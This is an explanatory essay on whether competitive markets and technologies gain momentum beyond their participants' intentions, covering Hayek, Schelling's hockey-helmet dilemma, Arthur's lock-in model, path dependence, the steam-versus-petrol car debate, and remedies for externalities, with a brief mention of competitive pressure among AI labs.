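# Do competitive markets and technological development reinforce themselves beyond what their participants intend?

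## What it means for a process to outrun its participants' intentions

Economists, historians and philosophers have long disagreed over whether markets and technologies gain momentum that their participants cannot control. Writers have made this claim about typewriter keyboards, railways and armaments. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that train the most capable AI models made a version of it about their own work, writing in *Pacing the Frontier* that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. If they are right, the people who build a technology may be unable to slow it through decisions made one company at a time. Whether and how often this happens depends on what it means for a process to outrun its participants' intentions.

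### Unintended, insensitive and unwanted outcomes

The phrase covers three claims that are easy to confuse. An outcome is unintended if nobody aimed at it. It is insensitive if it would have happened whatever any participant aimed at. It is unwanted if the participants would reject it but cannot stop it. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the other two.

Language is the usual example of an unintended result. Speakers try to make themselves understood, and in doing so they produce a grammar that none of them planned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* notes that no one had to invent the process by which natural languages evolve. The idea goes back at least to Adam Ferguson, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who wrote that nations stumble upon establishments that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design".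 Liberty Fund's page on the remark traces the economist Friedrich Hayek's "spontaneous order", or order that arises without a designer, back to it.

A market price is unintended in the same way, and it shows that an unintended outcome need not be unwanted. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) describes what happens when tin becomes scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has failed. The price rises. Users of tin economise or switch to substitutes, users of those substitutes adjust in turn, and the effect spreads through the economy even though hardly anyone knows what started it. Tin goes where people need it most, although nobody set out to send it there. Hayek thought this so useful that people would have hailed the price system as a triumph of the human mind if somebody had designed it. Buyers may complain about the price of tin,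 but that is different from collectively wishing that tin had no price.

An outcome can be insensitive to what each person does alone and quite sensitive to what people do together. In a supermarket with six open tills, the queues end up about equally long whichever one a particular shopper joins, because later arrivals go where the line is short. A shopper who wanted equal queues would get them without having caused them. But if all the shoppers agreed to stand at one till, the queues would be very uneven. Anyone who claims that nobody can change an outcome should therefore specify whether they mean people acting alone or together.

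The standard case of an unwanted outcome comes from ice hockey. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, began with a *Newsweek* report on players who went without helmets even after a stick had injured the brain of Teddy Green, of the Boston Bruins. One player told the magazine that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, that he didn't because the others didn't, and that nobody would mind if the league made them all do it. Another, Don Awrey, said he would start wearing one whatever anyone thought, but Schelling noted that television viewers in Boston knew he did not. According to a column on Schelling's work in the Taipei Times (2005), players voting in secret almost always favour a helmet rule. *Newsweek* also listed vanity and the fear of ridicule among the players' motives, so rivalry on the ice was only part of the explanation. Still, a rule could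 bring about a helmeted league, which no player could do by his own choice.

### Feedback, increasing returns and lock-in

Much of the argument depends on positive and negative feedback. In positive feedback, a change causes further change in the same direction, while in negative feedback, a change causes a response that opposes it. Suppose a messaging app has 10,000 more users than its rival, and newcomers prefer the larger network so strongly that the lead grows by half every month. Suppose also that bread costs 10 pence more than usual, and that extra supply from bakers halves the excess every month. The table shows both over five months, then again from a slightly different start.

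| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feedback: lead in thousands of users, from 10 | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 33.8 | 50.6 |
| The same, from 12 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.8 |
| Negative feedback: pence above the usual price, from 10 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| The same, from 12 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Under positive feedback, an initial difference of 2 between the two runs grows to about 10 by the fifth month. Under negative feedback, it shrinks to about an eighth of a penny. Calling feedback "positive" does not imply approval, since a panic is also positive feedback.

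The app is also a case of increasing returns, which means that the more people adopt a technology or product, the more the next adopter gains by choosing it. Puffert describes two common sources in *Path Dependence*. On the supply side, makers learn to produce a thing better or more cheaply as they produce more of it. On the demand side, each user benefits from having other users, as with telephones.

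A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on events along the way and not only on the starting conditions. Puffert's example is railway gauge, the width between the rails. George Stephenson had worked with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches on coal tramways near Newcastle, and he simply kept it when he engineered the Liverpool and Manchester Railway. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Later companies nearly always took the gauge of the lines they connected to, even where their own engineers favoured another. Over half of the world's railway routes now have Stephenson's gauge, although most engineering opinion has leaned towards a broader one.

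Many railway engineers would choose a wider gauge today if they could start over, but do not think the gain is worth the cost of conversion. This is lock-in, a state that small changes in prices or preferences can no longer reverse. Using a model of rival technologies, Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily displace a locked-in technology. Large changes sometimes displace one. Britain's Great Western Railway kept a different gauge for over half a century before giving it up in 1892.

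"Increasing returns" and "path dependence" are different concepts, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Page (2006) argues in *Path Dependence* that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to matter. Suppose every buyer prefers product A to product B from the start, and both improve equally with sales. Every buyer will choose A regardless of the order in which they arrive, so only one outcome is possible despite the increasing returns. Page also points out that constraints can make history matter without increasing returns. For example, a town square with room for one large building will hold whichever building the town puts up first. Showing that a technology gains from its own popularity therefore does not show that another could have won.

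### Competition and the collective action problem

Rivalry can take people beyond what they intend in two ways. The first is competitive selection, in which those who follow the more competitive practice grow while the others shrink or are replaced, whatever either group wants. Suppose half of a town's cafés open on Sundays and earn enough to start new branches, while the rest lose customers and close. After some years almost every café opens on Sundays, although no owner has changed their practice.

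The other way a process can outrun its participants' intentions is through their own choices, starting with an externality, a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. For example, a householder buys coal from a merchant, and the smoke dirties a neighbour's washing. The price of coal does not include the damage to the washing, which limits what Hayek's argument about tin can establish. Schelling uses "externality" more broadly, for any case in which one person's choice matters to another or affects what the other should choose.

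When externalities fall on other participants, the result may be a collective action problem, in which all would prefer that everyone show restraint, but each gains by not restraining itself. EconPort's *Hockey Helmet Rules Game*, a classroom exercise, reduces the helmet case to two teams, the Penguins and the Thrashers. Players without helmets see and hear a little better, overheat less and look more intimidating. They also get hurt more often, but they value the better odds of winning above the extra safety. The exercise only ranks the outcomes, so the point values used here are invented to make the structure easier to see. A helmet's protection is worth 2 points to the team that wears it. A bareheaded team gains 3 points against a helmeted one, which loses 3. If both teams play bareheaded, the advantages cancel. The Penguins' payoff comes first in each cell.

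| | Thrashers wear helmets | Thrashers play bareheaded |
|---|---|---|
| **Penguins wear helmets** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Penguins play bareheaded** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The Penguins do better without helmets whether the Thrashers wear them (3 against 2) or not (0 against −1). The Thrashers reason in the same way, so both teams play without helmets and finish with 0, when they could each have had 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Schelling analyses it by separating the effect of a choice on the chooser, which he calls the "internality", from its effect on the other player. Putting on helmets takes 1 point from a team and gives its opponents 3, whatever the opponents do. Because the effect on the opponents is larger, both teams would be better off if both wore helmets, but neither has a reason to begin.

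The collective action problem depends on the order of the payoffs. It exists only when the value of the protection, *s*, is greater than 0 and smaller than the advantage, *e*. If *s* rises from 2 to 4, both teams wear helmets without any rule. To establish that rivals face such a problem, one therefore has to know how they value each outcome, not just that they compete fiercely. The Axios headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) places AI companies in this table, which presupposes that each would gain by racing whatever the others did and would still prefer that all went slower.

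When there are many players, Schelling uses *k* for the size of the smallest group whose members do better by restraining themselves than they would if nobody did, even while everyone outside the group carries on as before. The outsiders do better still, which the members may resent. If whalers want a lighthouse, they need only enough contributors to keep each one's share of the cost small. A limit on the catch is harder, because it depends on how many whalers stay out. If enough whalers are unrestrained, no group of restrained ones can benefit, however large it is.

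### Contingency and inevitability

Path dependence and technological determinism are both used to argue that participants are not in control. Technological determinism is the family of claims that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Its strong form contradicts path dependence when both are applied to the same outcome. If the railway gauge is path-dependent, a small event decided it, and an engineer with different habits would have led to a different gauge. If it was technologically determined, railways would have ended up with 4 feet 8½ inches regardless of such events.

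*Nature and history* (Bouterse 2016), a thesis on how historians explain science, gives a useful definition of what is in dispute. History is contingent to the extent that its possible paths diverge, and inevitable to the extent that they converge. This differs from physical determinism, the view that any state of the world allows only one later state. Bouterse's example is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. Even if strict physical laws hold, a slightly different morning might have left the archduke alive and Europe at peace, or the war might have come anyway. The feedback table shows the same distinction. A fixed rule produces every number in it, yet the runs diverge under positive feedback and converge under negative feedback.

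Both descriptions can be true of the same history if they apply to different features. Page discusses the settlement of the American West, which politicians of the 1840s called "manifest destiny". The regions that gained people in 1852 depended on where settlers had gone in the previous three years. The expansion itself may not have, since people would probably have moved from Ohio to California even without the gold strike near Sutter's Mill. Similarly, the exact railway gauge could be an accident even if the coming of railways was not. Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once each side specifies which outcome it is explaining.

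The remaining disagreement is about when, if ever, participants can change the outcome. On the path-dependent view they can, usually early, before anyone knows which choices will matter. Bouterse argues that if science has a contingent history, the content of science in 2065 was far more settled by 2015 than it had been in 1915, because many of the alternatives had fallen away. On this view, someone who wants a different result should act early or be ready to take on the burden of a coordinated switch later. On the determinist view, early action is as futile as late action, so the sensible course is to prepare for what is coming. Neither view implies that the outcome is unwanted.

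### Five accounts

There are five competing accounts of where the momentum comes from, or why it is an illusion. The theory of lock-in through increasing returns, developed by Arthur and the economic historian Paul David, holds that small early events tip adopters towards one technology and each adoption gives the next adopter more reason to follow. Defenders of self-correcting competition reply that a bad outcome seldom lasts, because somebody can profit by offering a better one. A third account, selection by competition, holds that firms and states with the more competitive practice displace the rest, so the practice spreads whatever its followers would have preferred. Theorists of autonomous technology or capital hold that one or the other develops by a logic of its own, and that people end up fitting their aims to it. Those who stress direction by institutions answer that laws, public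 spending and organised choice determine what markets reward and what inventors work on, and that people can change all three.

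## Increasing returns and lock-in: the account of Brian Arthur and Paul David

Lock-in theory explains how a market can settle on one of several workable technologies without anyone having chosen it for the market as a whole. Brian Arthur developed the theory mathematically, and his Stanford colleague Paul David applied it to economic history. In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall had seen that if several firms each produce more cheaply as they grow, one of them will take the whole market, but he could not say which. In *Increasing Returns*, Arthur recalls resolving this by treating the market as a process in time, in which small random events can tip the balance towards one firm or another. Four leading journals turned his paper down over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989.

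*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), the original version, begins with an island where cars are introduced at about the same time. The drivers do not care whether they keep left or right, so at first some drive on each side. Once one side gets ahead by chance, it becomes the safer one to join, and eventually everyone drives on it. A dog running into the road on the first day could determine which side that is. Later, small rewards to individual drivers for changing sides would achieve nothing.

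### Why a technology may pay more as it spreads

The theory depends on technologies having increasing returns. One source is learning by using. Supersonic aircraft improved quickly once designs had been flown, and later buyers benefited. Another is scale. A railway that carries more freight can carry each ton more cheaply, which draws customers from the roads and lowers its costs further. A third is network effects, as with telephones.

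Complementary investment also favours whatever is already in use, because people buy equipment and acquire skills to fit it. David stressed this in his early articles, which, in Puffert's summary, named three conditions for path dependence: parts that must fit one another, increasing returns to using a common technique, and investments that are costly to reverse. None of the early railways' original track or rolling stock is still in service, but companies never replaced all of it at once, so new track and rolling stock had to fit what was already in use.

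Finally, expectations can fulfil themselves. People who must match each other's choices will pick what they think the others will pick, even on little evidence. David (1994) argues in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* that shared past experience leads people to expect the same things, which lets them coordinate without anyone directing them.

Many technologies have no such advantage. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first. Arthur expected power sources of this kind to share the market in a fairly predictable way.

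### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Nobody owns either, so nobody can cut their prices or promote them. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, as their old equipment wears out. Each picks whichever technology gives the higher return at that moment and keeps it, and later improvements do not affect the version they bought. Half of the adopters are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who naturally prefer B.

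The payoffs below are invented, but they have the form that Arthur used.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| **R-type** | 10 + 0.2 for each past adopter of A | 9.1 + 0.2 for each past adopter of B |
| **S-type** | 8.7 + 0.2 for each past adopter of A | 10 + 0.2 for each past adopter of B |

An R-type starts with a preference for A worth 0.9. Each additional adopter in B's lead reduces that preference by 0.2, so R-types switch to B once it leads by more than 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5. S-types start with a preference for B worth 1.3 and switch to A once it leads by more than 1.3 ÷ 0.2 = 6.5. In general, the lead needed to make a type switch is the strength of its natural preference divided by the gain from each past adopter, regardless of the total number of adopters.

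A's lead, *d*, is negative when B is ahead. Between the thresholds, every R-type adds 1 to *d* and every S-type subtracts 1. Since the next arrival is equally likely to be either, *d* follows a random walk, like the winnings of someone betting on coin tosses. At −5 even R-types choose B, and at +7 even S-types choose A. From then on the lead can only grow, so these thresholds are called absorbing barriers. With an unlimited supply of adopters, *d* is certain to reach one of them eventually.

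A's chance of winning follows from a problem called the gambler's ruin. Let *p(d)* be that chance when A's lead is *d*. The next adopter moves the lead up or down by 1 with equal probability, so *p(d)* is the average of *p(d − 1)* and *p(d + 1)*. It therefore rises in equal steps, from 0 at −5 to 1 at +7, which is 12 steps of 1/12 each. The contest starts at 0, five steps up, so A wins with probability 5/12 and B with probability 7/12. B is more likely to win because its supporters, who are no more numerous than A's, hold out longer.

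Similar reasoning gives the average length of the contest. The expected number of adoptions still to come must be 0 at both barriers and, at every point between them, 1 more than the average of the values on either side. The formula (*d* + 5) × (7 − *d*) meets both conditions and gives 35 at *d* = 0.

Small events therefore matter a good deal at the start. If the first adopter is an R-type, A's chance of winning rises from 5/12 to 6/12, and if it is an S-type, the chance falls to 4/12. With seven R-types and five S-types, order alone can decide which technology all twelve choose. If the R-types all come first, A leads by 7 and the S-types choose A too. If the S-types all come first, B leads by 5 and the R-types choose B too.

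Once the lead crosses a barrier, the same small influences stop working. When A's lead has just reached 7, an S-type gains only 0.1 by choosing A, so a subsidy of 0.2 on B would win the S-types back. Fifty adopters later, the lead is 57 and the subsidy would have to exceed 10.1, which is more than B was originally worth to them. Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favourite should support it at the outset, but added that the government may have no good way of knowing which technology deserves the help.

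### What changes under increasing returns

Arthur compared this result with two other cases, imagining an observer who knows every payoff but not the order in which adopters will arrive. If returns are constant, R-types always choose A and S-types always choose B. The lead still wanders, but it grows much more slowly than the market. After 10,000 adoptions a typical lead is about 100, which gives the leader 50.5% of the market. If returns diminish, a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it, and when it gets too far ahead, both types choose the other one. The barriers then reflect the random walk instead of absorbing it, and the market again splits evenly.

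Arthur asked whether the outcome in each case was efficient, flexible, predictable and ergodic. An outcome is efficient if adopters never pass over an option that would have given them a higher return. It is flexible if a small tax or subsidy can always change some later choices. It is predictable if the observer can forecast market shares with an error that disappears as the market grows. It is ergodic if different orders of arrival almost certainly lead to the same shares, so that small events average out.

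| Returns to adoption | Necessarily efficient | Necessarily flexible | Predictable | Ergodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | No | No | No | No |

The constant-returns case is not flexible because each type of adopter prefers its own technology by a fixed margin, which a very small subsidy does not overcome.

The last column mattered most to David. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David 2000) defines a process as path dependent when it is not ergodic, meaning it cannot escape its own history. David denied that this implies waste, and wrote that he had not been drawn to the idea by a worry about inefficiency. The worked example supports him, because whichever technology wins, one type of adopter gets its favourite and the other does not, and neither result is plainly worse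 for everyone.

Arthur used a case with only one type of adopter to show that everyone can lose. Suppose technology A gives each adopter a payoff of 10 plus 0.1 for each past adopter, and B gives 8 plus 0.5 for each past adopter. The first adopter chooses A because 10 is more than 8. That raises A's payoff to 10.1 and leaves B's at 8, so the second adopter also chooses A, as does everyone after that. Yet B's payoff would have matched A's after five adoptions and exceeded it from then on. A hundred people who all choose A receive a total of 1,495, but they would have received 3,275 from B. The first five would have received only 6 less in total from B than from A.

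This outcome is unwanted in the full sense, since all but the earliest adopters would prefer that B had won and none can bring that about alone. After a hundred adoptions of A, a newcomer who tries B gets 8 instead of 20. Chance plays no part, because with one type of adopter the order of arrival does not matter, and an observer could have predicted A's victory from the start. The stylised case that shows the waste most clearly is therefore not path dependent. As the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis pointed out, it also requires that nobody own B, because an owner could pay the first five adopters to use it.

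### How far the model reaches

Arthur explicitly assumed that adopters cannot wait for a technology to improve and do not need to guess what later adopters will do. He thought that such guessing would usually strengthen the tendency to lock in, and the abstract of his 1989 article states that rational expectations about later choices can have this effect. If the number of adopters is limited, they may run out before the walk reaches a barrier.

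He also noted that both technologies can survive if their returns level off. If A and B in the worked example each stop improving after the fourth adopter, the most that either can gain on the other is 0.8, which is too little to overcome a natural preference of 0.9 or 1.3. R-types therefore keep buying A, and S-types keep buying B. Differences between users can also keep both technologies in use. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, shared the market into the 1920s because the mule could handle a wider range of cotton and manufacturers had access to different grades.

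A less obvious weakness appears when the market is large. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *Competing Technologies*, simulated Arthur's model with 10,000 adopters and thresholds at a lead of 60. All ten runs locked in. When they assumed that adopters do not notice a gap smaller than 5% of the market and follow their natural preference instead, nine of the ten runs avoided lock-in. This is because the threshold is a fixed number of adopters. A lead of 61 is more than 5% of the market only while there are fewer than 1,220 adopters, so a technology must pull ahead very early to lock in the market. Lock-ins also tended to disappear when adopters noticed every gap but would not abandon their favourite for a gain of less than 5%.

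Lock-in in the basic model thus depends on buyers responding to very slight advantages. That is plausible for a firm buying machinery on thin margins, but less so for someone buying a car they like. But once the simulated markets had locked in, they were very stable. Making B ten times as attractive and A a tenth as attractive never dislodged A, though a further tenfold change did.

### Page's kinds of history dependence

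Even strongly increasing returns may not make history matter, as Arthur's case with one type of adopter shows. In *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, Page (2005) distinguished several meanings of "history matters" and then proved the point about increasing returns using urns of coloured balls.

He distinguished history's effect on outcomes at a given moment from its effect in the long run. In early Stuart England, eligible men took turns in elected office. Who held a seat next depended on who had held it last, but in the long run each man served about equally often, whoever had held it first.

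Page also asked how much of the past one needs to know to predict what comes next. In a state-dependent process, which has a finite number of possible states, the present state is enough. If two parties alternate at the top of the ballot paper, the order on the last ballot determines the order on the next. In what he called a "phat"-dependent process (an anagram of "path"), the tally of past events matters but their sequence does not. A juror who considers only how many colleagues have said "guilty" is part of such a process. If the juror also cares who spoke first, the process is path-dependent in Page's strict sense. Arthur's model is phat-dependent in its adoptions, because the next adopter needs to know only how many people have chosen A and how many B. The order of arrivals still matters because it determines those numbers.

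The standard illustration of increasing returns is an urn that starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, then repeats this indefinitely. The proportion of maroon balls eventually settles near a fixed value, which can be anything between 0 and 1 depending on the early draws.

In one of Page's two variations on the urn, there are four colours. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, and green and brown are paired in the same way. Every draw makes the colour just drawn less likely next time, so no colour has increasing returns. But red and maroon together behave exactly like one colour in the standard urn, so the long-run division between the two pairs still depends on history. Mutual support between different things, such as laws and the organisations that grow up around them, can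 therefore produce path dependence without increasing returns.

The other version gives brown an advantage. A maroon draw adds one ball of each colour, while a brown draw adds only brown balls, in numbers that rise every period. Each colour becomes more likely after it is drawn, so both have increasing returns, yet brown fills almost the whole urn every time. Page applied this to the car industry, arguing that steam, electric and petrol cars all had increasing returns, but that petrol's were so much larger that it would win even if history were rerun a million times.

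### Steam cars and petrol cars

Arthur had used the same contest to argue the reverse. In his account, petrol gained its edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol and multiplied the advantage through their production runs. Arthur cited engineering studies suggesting that steam might have been better with equal development. In one, from 1970, NASA estimated that a steam system could weigh about the same as a conventional car's and cost no more in fuel.

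Production figures do not fit Arthur's dates. In 1900 American makers built 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and only 936 petrol cars, according to Foreman-Peck's *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*. By 1904 they were making more than 21,000 cars a year, all but about 300 with internal combustion engines. Petrol took over before large-scale production could have given petrol cars much of a cost advantage, since Ford's Model T did not appear until 1908. Positive feedback should also have helped steam while it was ahead. A defender of Arthur could reply that a lead can reverse before lock-in, but petrol clearly had not locked in by 1898, at least in the United States.

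Foreman-Peck (2019), in *An American and European Technological Difference*, offers the price of fuel as an alternative explanation. Steam cars also burned petrol or paraffin, but used it to heat water. In an American trial in 1901 they averaged 8.4 miles per gallon, against 16.1 for cars with internal combustion engines. American petrol was cheap, and steam cars were simple to build and needed no gearbox. In Europe fuel cost two or three times as much. Using consumption figures from a British trial, Foreman-Peck calculated that a European who drove 6,000 miles a year for five years would pay roughly £40 more to fuel a steam car. That nearly cancelled the price difference between an American Locomobile steamer at £200 and a small French petrol car at £245. Europeans therefore concentrated on petrol engines and improved them quickly, and American firms later adopted the results.

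He also calculated that if steam had an even chance of winning in each of four countries, it would have lost in all four only about 6% of the time. This assumes that the four contests were independent, but his own evidence suggests that knowledge crossed borders, so the four defeats may count as little more than one. American companies hired French engineers, and Henry Ford took a crashed French car apart to learn what its valves were made of.

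The evidence about fuel is more persuasive, but increasing returns still played a part. European engines got better because people built, raced and repaired them, which is learning by using. The evidence challenges the role of accident, since fuel prices gave Europeans a reason to start with petrol. On this reading, the contest resembles Page's biased urn more than Arthur's random walk. We cannot tell from the fuel consumption of cars built in 1901 whether steam would have been the better technology after decades of equal investment.

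## Competition as a self-correcting process: the mainstream market account

Economists usually hold that competition corrects mistakes instead of magnifying them. If a price is too high, or a product is worse than it could be, somebody can make money by offering a better deal. Adam Smith gave the classic account in *Of the Natural and Market Price of Commodities*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776).

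### How a shortage ends

Smith's "natural price" is the price that just covers the usual rent, wages and profit. A public mourning raises the price of black cloth above that level. Merchants who have it in stock make unusually high profits, journeymen tailors earn more, and coloured silks get cheaper because hardly anyone will buy them for six months or a year.

As an invented example of how the price comes down again, suppose a city buys 1,000 yards of black cloth a month at a natural price of 10 shillings a yard. When the king dies, people want 1,400 yards at that price, but dealers have only 1,000. For each shilling the price rises, buyers do without 20 yards, perhaps by dyeing old coats, so the price reaches 30 shillings before demand matches supply. The high price also attracts new sellers. If they add 10 yards to the monthly supply for every shilling above the natural price, 200 more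 yards arrive in the second month and the price falls to 20 shillings, then to 15 in the third month and 12.5 in the fourth.

This is negative feedback, which works through substitution and entry and can overshoot. If sellers added 25 yards per shilling, the price would fall to 5 shillings in the second month and rise to 11.25 in the third. Smith allowed that new rivals might push a price below its natural level for a time.

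Smith also listed what prevents the correction. Merchants try to hide a high price because it would attract competitors, though such secrets seldom last. A dyer who finds a cheap way to make a colour may keep the method secret for life. Monopolies and apprenticeship laws can keep prices up for as long as the authorities maintain them, and the best French vineyards can charge more indefinitely because nobody can make more of their soil.

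### Knowledge that nobody holds as a whole

Hayek thought a government that tried to distribute the cloth itself would lack the necessary knowledge, much of which concerns particular times and places. One person knows of a machine that stands idle half the week, and another knows of a cargo ship about to sail half empty. Officials cannot turn such facts into statistics without lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter to the decision. Prices let people combine their local knowledge with a rough measure of how scarce everything else is. As in the tin example, a distant weaver can respond to the price of cloth without knowing that the king has died.

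Hayek wrote that people had stumbled on the price system without understanding it and were still far from making the best use of it. He defended it because nobody had designed an alternative that kept its main advantages, such as people's freedom to choose their work and use their own knowledge in it.

### The first welfare theorem

Later economists proved a more exact claim, the first welfare theorem. It states that if there is a market for everything that matters to anyone, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other possible allocation would make everyone better off. Arrow, in *The Organization of Economic Activity* (1969), describes a competitive equilibrium as a set of prices at which households buy what they like best among the things they can afford, firms produce whatever earns the most profit, and supply equals demand.

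To prove this, suppose another allocation would make everyone better off. At current prices, each household's new bundle must cost more than the household can spend, or it would have bought that bundle already. Together, then, the new bundles cost more than everyone's combined income. That income is the value of what people own plus firms' profits, and firms already make the largest profits they can at those prices. No change in production could therefore yield goods worth enough to fill the new bundles, so the supposed allocation is impossible.

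The theorem's conditions are hard to meet, and if any one of them fails, a market can leave people with an outcome even though they would all prefer another possible one.

| Condition | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| Buyers and sellers take prices as given | A monopolist undersupplies the market to keep the price up |
| Everyone knows the prices and what they are buying | Buyers cannot tell sound used cars from faulty ones, so owners of sound cars do not sell |
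| People affect one another only through prices | Coal smoke dirties a neighbour's washing |
| Markets cover future goods as well as present ones | Later adopters of a technology cannot pay the first ones to choose it |
| Trading is costless | Legal fees exceed the gain from a deal |
| A competitive equilibrium exists | One more unit costs a firm less than its average unit, so pricing at the cost of that extra unit would lose money |

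The last failure occurs when increasing returns extend over a range that is large relative to the economy. Arrow noted that a competitive equilibrium cannot exist in that case, so the theorem cannot be used to settle whether Arthur was right about lock-in. The condition about future goods is unmet almost everywhere, because most future transactions have no present market. Hayek distrusted this style of analysis because he thought that treating all the facts as known assumed away the problem that prices solve.

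### Three degrees of path dependence

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the best-known reply to the theory of lock-in, Liebowitz and Margolis separated three claims that they thought other writers had treated as one.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. A boy who happens to part his hair on the left, for example, may do so all his life. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. A town might lay gas pipes under every street a few years before an unforeseen invention makes electric heating cheaper. In third-degree path dependence, people end up on the worse path even though a better one was feasible and someone knew, or could have found out, that it was better. Liebowitz and Margolis imagine that most buyers of video recorders prefer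 one format, but each is unaware that the others agree. A slim lead for the other format could then grow into dominance.

Only the third case is a remediable error. The first has nothing to correct, and in the second a better choice would have required knowledge that nobody had. Liebowitz and Margolis take the test of remediability from the economist Oliver Williamson and apply it strictly. They count the cost of getting millions of people to switch like any other cost, so if it exceeds the benefit, not switching is efficient.

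That is a sensible test for a government deciding whether to intervene, but it does not show that participants control the outcome. Railway engineers who keep Stephenson's gauge today are making no remediable error, but many of them would not have chosen it. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, argues that the dispute between David and his two critics is really about policy. Both sides doubt the textbook picture of perfect competition, but they disagree about whether departures from it justify intervention.

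### The reply to Arthur

Liebowitz and Margolis first argue that if nobody can tell that the less popular technology would eventually be better, choosing the more popular one is at most a second-degree error. If everyone can tell, and each user's benefit depends on the final number of users, people can all choose the better technology, expecting others to do the same. They point out that this is an equilibrium, but everyone choosing the worse technology is also an equilibrium, because anyone who expects others to choose it does best by joining them. Knowledge alone therefore doesn't ensure that people choose the better technology, and their reply depends mainly on ownership.

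They illustrate it with two towns in which firms benefit from having other firms nearby. A landowner in the town with the better prospects can offer the first arrivals cheap long leases, or pay them to come, and recover the money from later tenants. The owner of a patent can do the same with a technology.

Arthur's case with one type of adopter shows how much this can change. In the version used earlier, A's payoff starts at 10 and B's at 8, but B's grows faster. If someone owns B, they would have to pay the first adopter 2 to choose it over A, the second 1.5, the third 1 and the fourth 0.5. After spending 5 in total, the owner can charge every adopter from the sixth onwards and collect up to 2,280 by the hundredth.

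A technology's owner can displace even an established rival by paying people to adopt it. After a hundred adoptions of A, the owner of B must pay the next 24 adopters a total of 150, and earns it back by the 49th. This is worth doing only if enough new adopters are still to come, so lock-in should be weaker in a growing market than in a shrinking one. The owner could also take on the adopters' risk by renting out the technology or guaranteeing to buy it back if it fails to spread.

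But the gain may not go to the adopters. If B's owner charges as much as possible from the start, the first hundred adopters end up with 10 each, or 1,000 in total, instead of the 1,495 they would have had from A. The owner makes 2,275, so total wealth is higher, and Liebowitz and Margolis use a standard of efficiency that adds up gains regardless of who receives them. If A had an owner too, the two owners would have to bid for adopters, who would then keep more of the gain.

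### Where ownership is not enough

In a related paper on networks, Margolis and Liebowitz give the English language as an example of a network that apparently nobody can own, though its speakers benefit from one another. They accept that the market fails when a network has no owner, but argue that in their model this failure affects the network's size, not the choice between networks. Too few people join because nobody rewards them for the benefit they bring to existing members.

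In other cases, owners exist but cannot capture enough of the gain. Fast imitation ends a shortage quickly, as with black cloth, but it also removes the later profits that would repay an owner for subsidising a better technology. Owners can also obstruct one another, as in Arrow's example of a developer who needs every plot on a site. Each landowner can hold out for the project's entire net benefit, so the deal may never happen. Governments use compulsory purchase to avoid this.

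The reply is weakest when a technology harms people who neither own nor use it. The owner earns what users will pay, so harm to anyone else does not reduce the profit. Ownership may also help a harmful technology spread, because the owner can subsidise its first users. The victims could in principle pay the users to stop, but the victims of something like air pollution are too numerous to negotiate, and each would rather let the others pay.

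### Taxes, liability and property rights

The standard remedy is to make people bear the costs they impose on others. Suppose a ton of coal sells for 10 shillings and does 3 shillings' worth of damage to the neighbours' washing. A householder who values the coal at 11 shillings buys it, although its full cost is 13. A tax of 3 shillings raises the price to 13, so he no longer buys it, while a householder who values it at 15 pays the tax and goes on burning coal. Liability has a similar effect if the neighbours can sue for the 3 shillings.

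Property rights can do the same for a shared resource. Suppose each boat on a lake catches 12 fish a day minus one for every boat on the water, and a day's work elsewhere is worth 4 fish. If anyone may fish, boats keep coming until there are eight, each catching 4. If an owner charged each boat 4 fish a day, only four would come, each catching 8. The total catch is 32 either way, but the fee frees four crews for other work. A daily tax of 4 fish per boat would have the same effect, except that the gain would go to the treasury instead of the owner.

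A loss to an outsider does not always justify a tax. When a fashion for boots raises the price of leather, saddlers pay more, but leather sellers receive the extra money. The economist A. C. Pigou originally wanted to tax industries whose growth raised their costs in this way, but others soon objected that the extra payments were only transfers.

All three remedies assume an authority that can impose them on every competitor. Suppose two brickmakers can each supply a load for 10 shillings, and each load does 3 shillings of smoke damage. If only one of them has to pay for the damage, its price rises to 13, its customers go to the other, and there is as much smoke as before. The authority also has to estimate the damage without a market price, which is a form of Hayek's knowledge problem.

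Countries usually have no such authority over them, and the alternative is to bargain. Arrow remarked that states often fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all, because each tries to get as much of the gain as it can.

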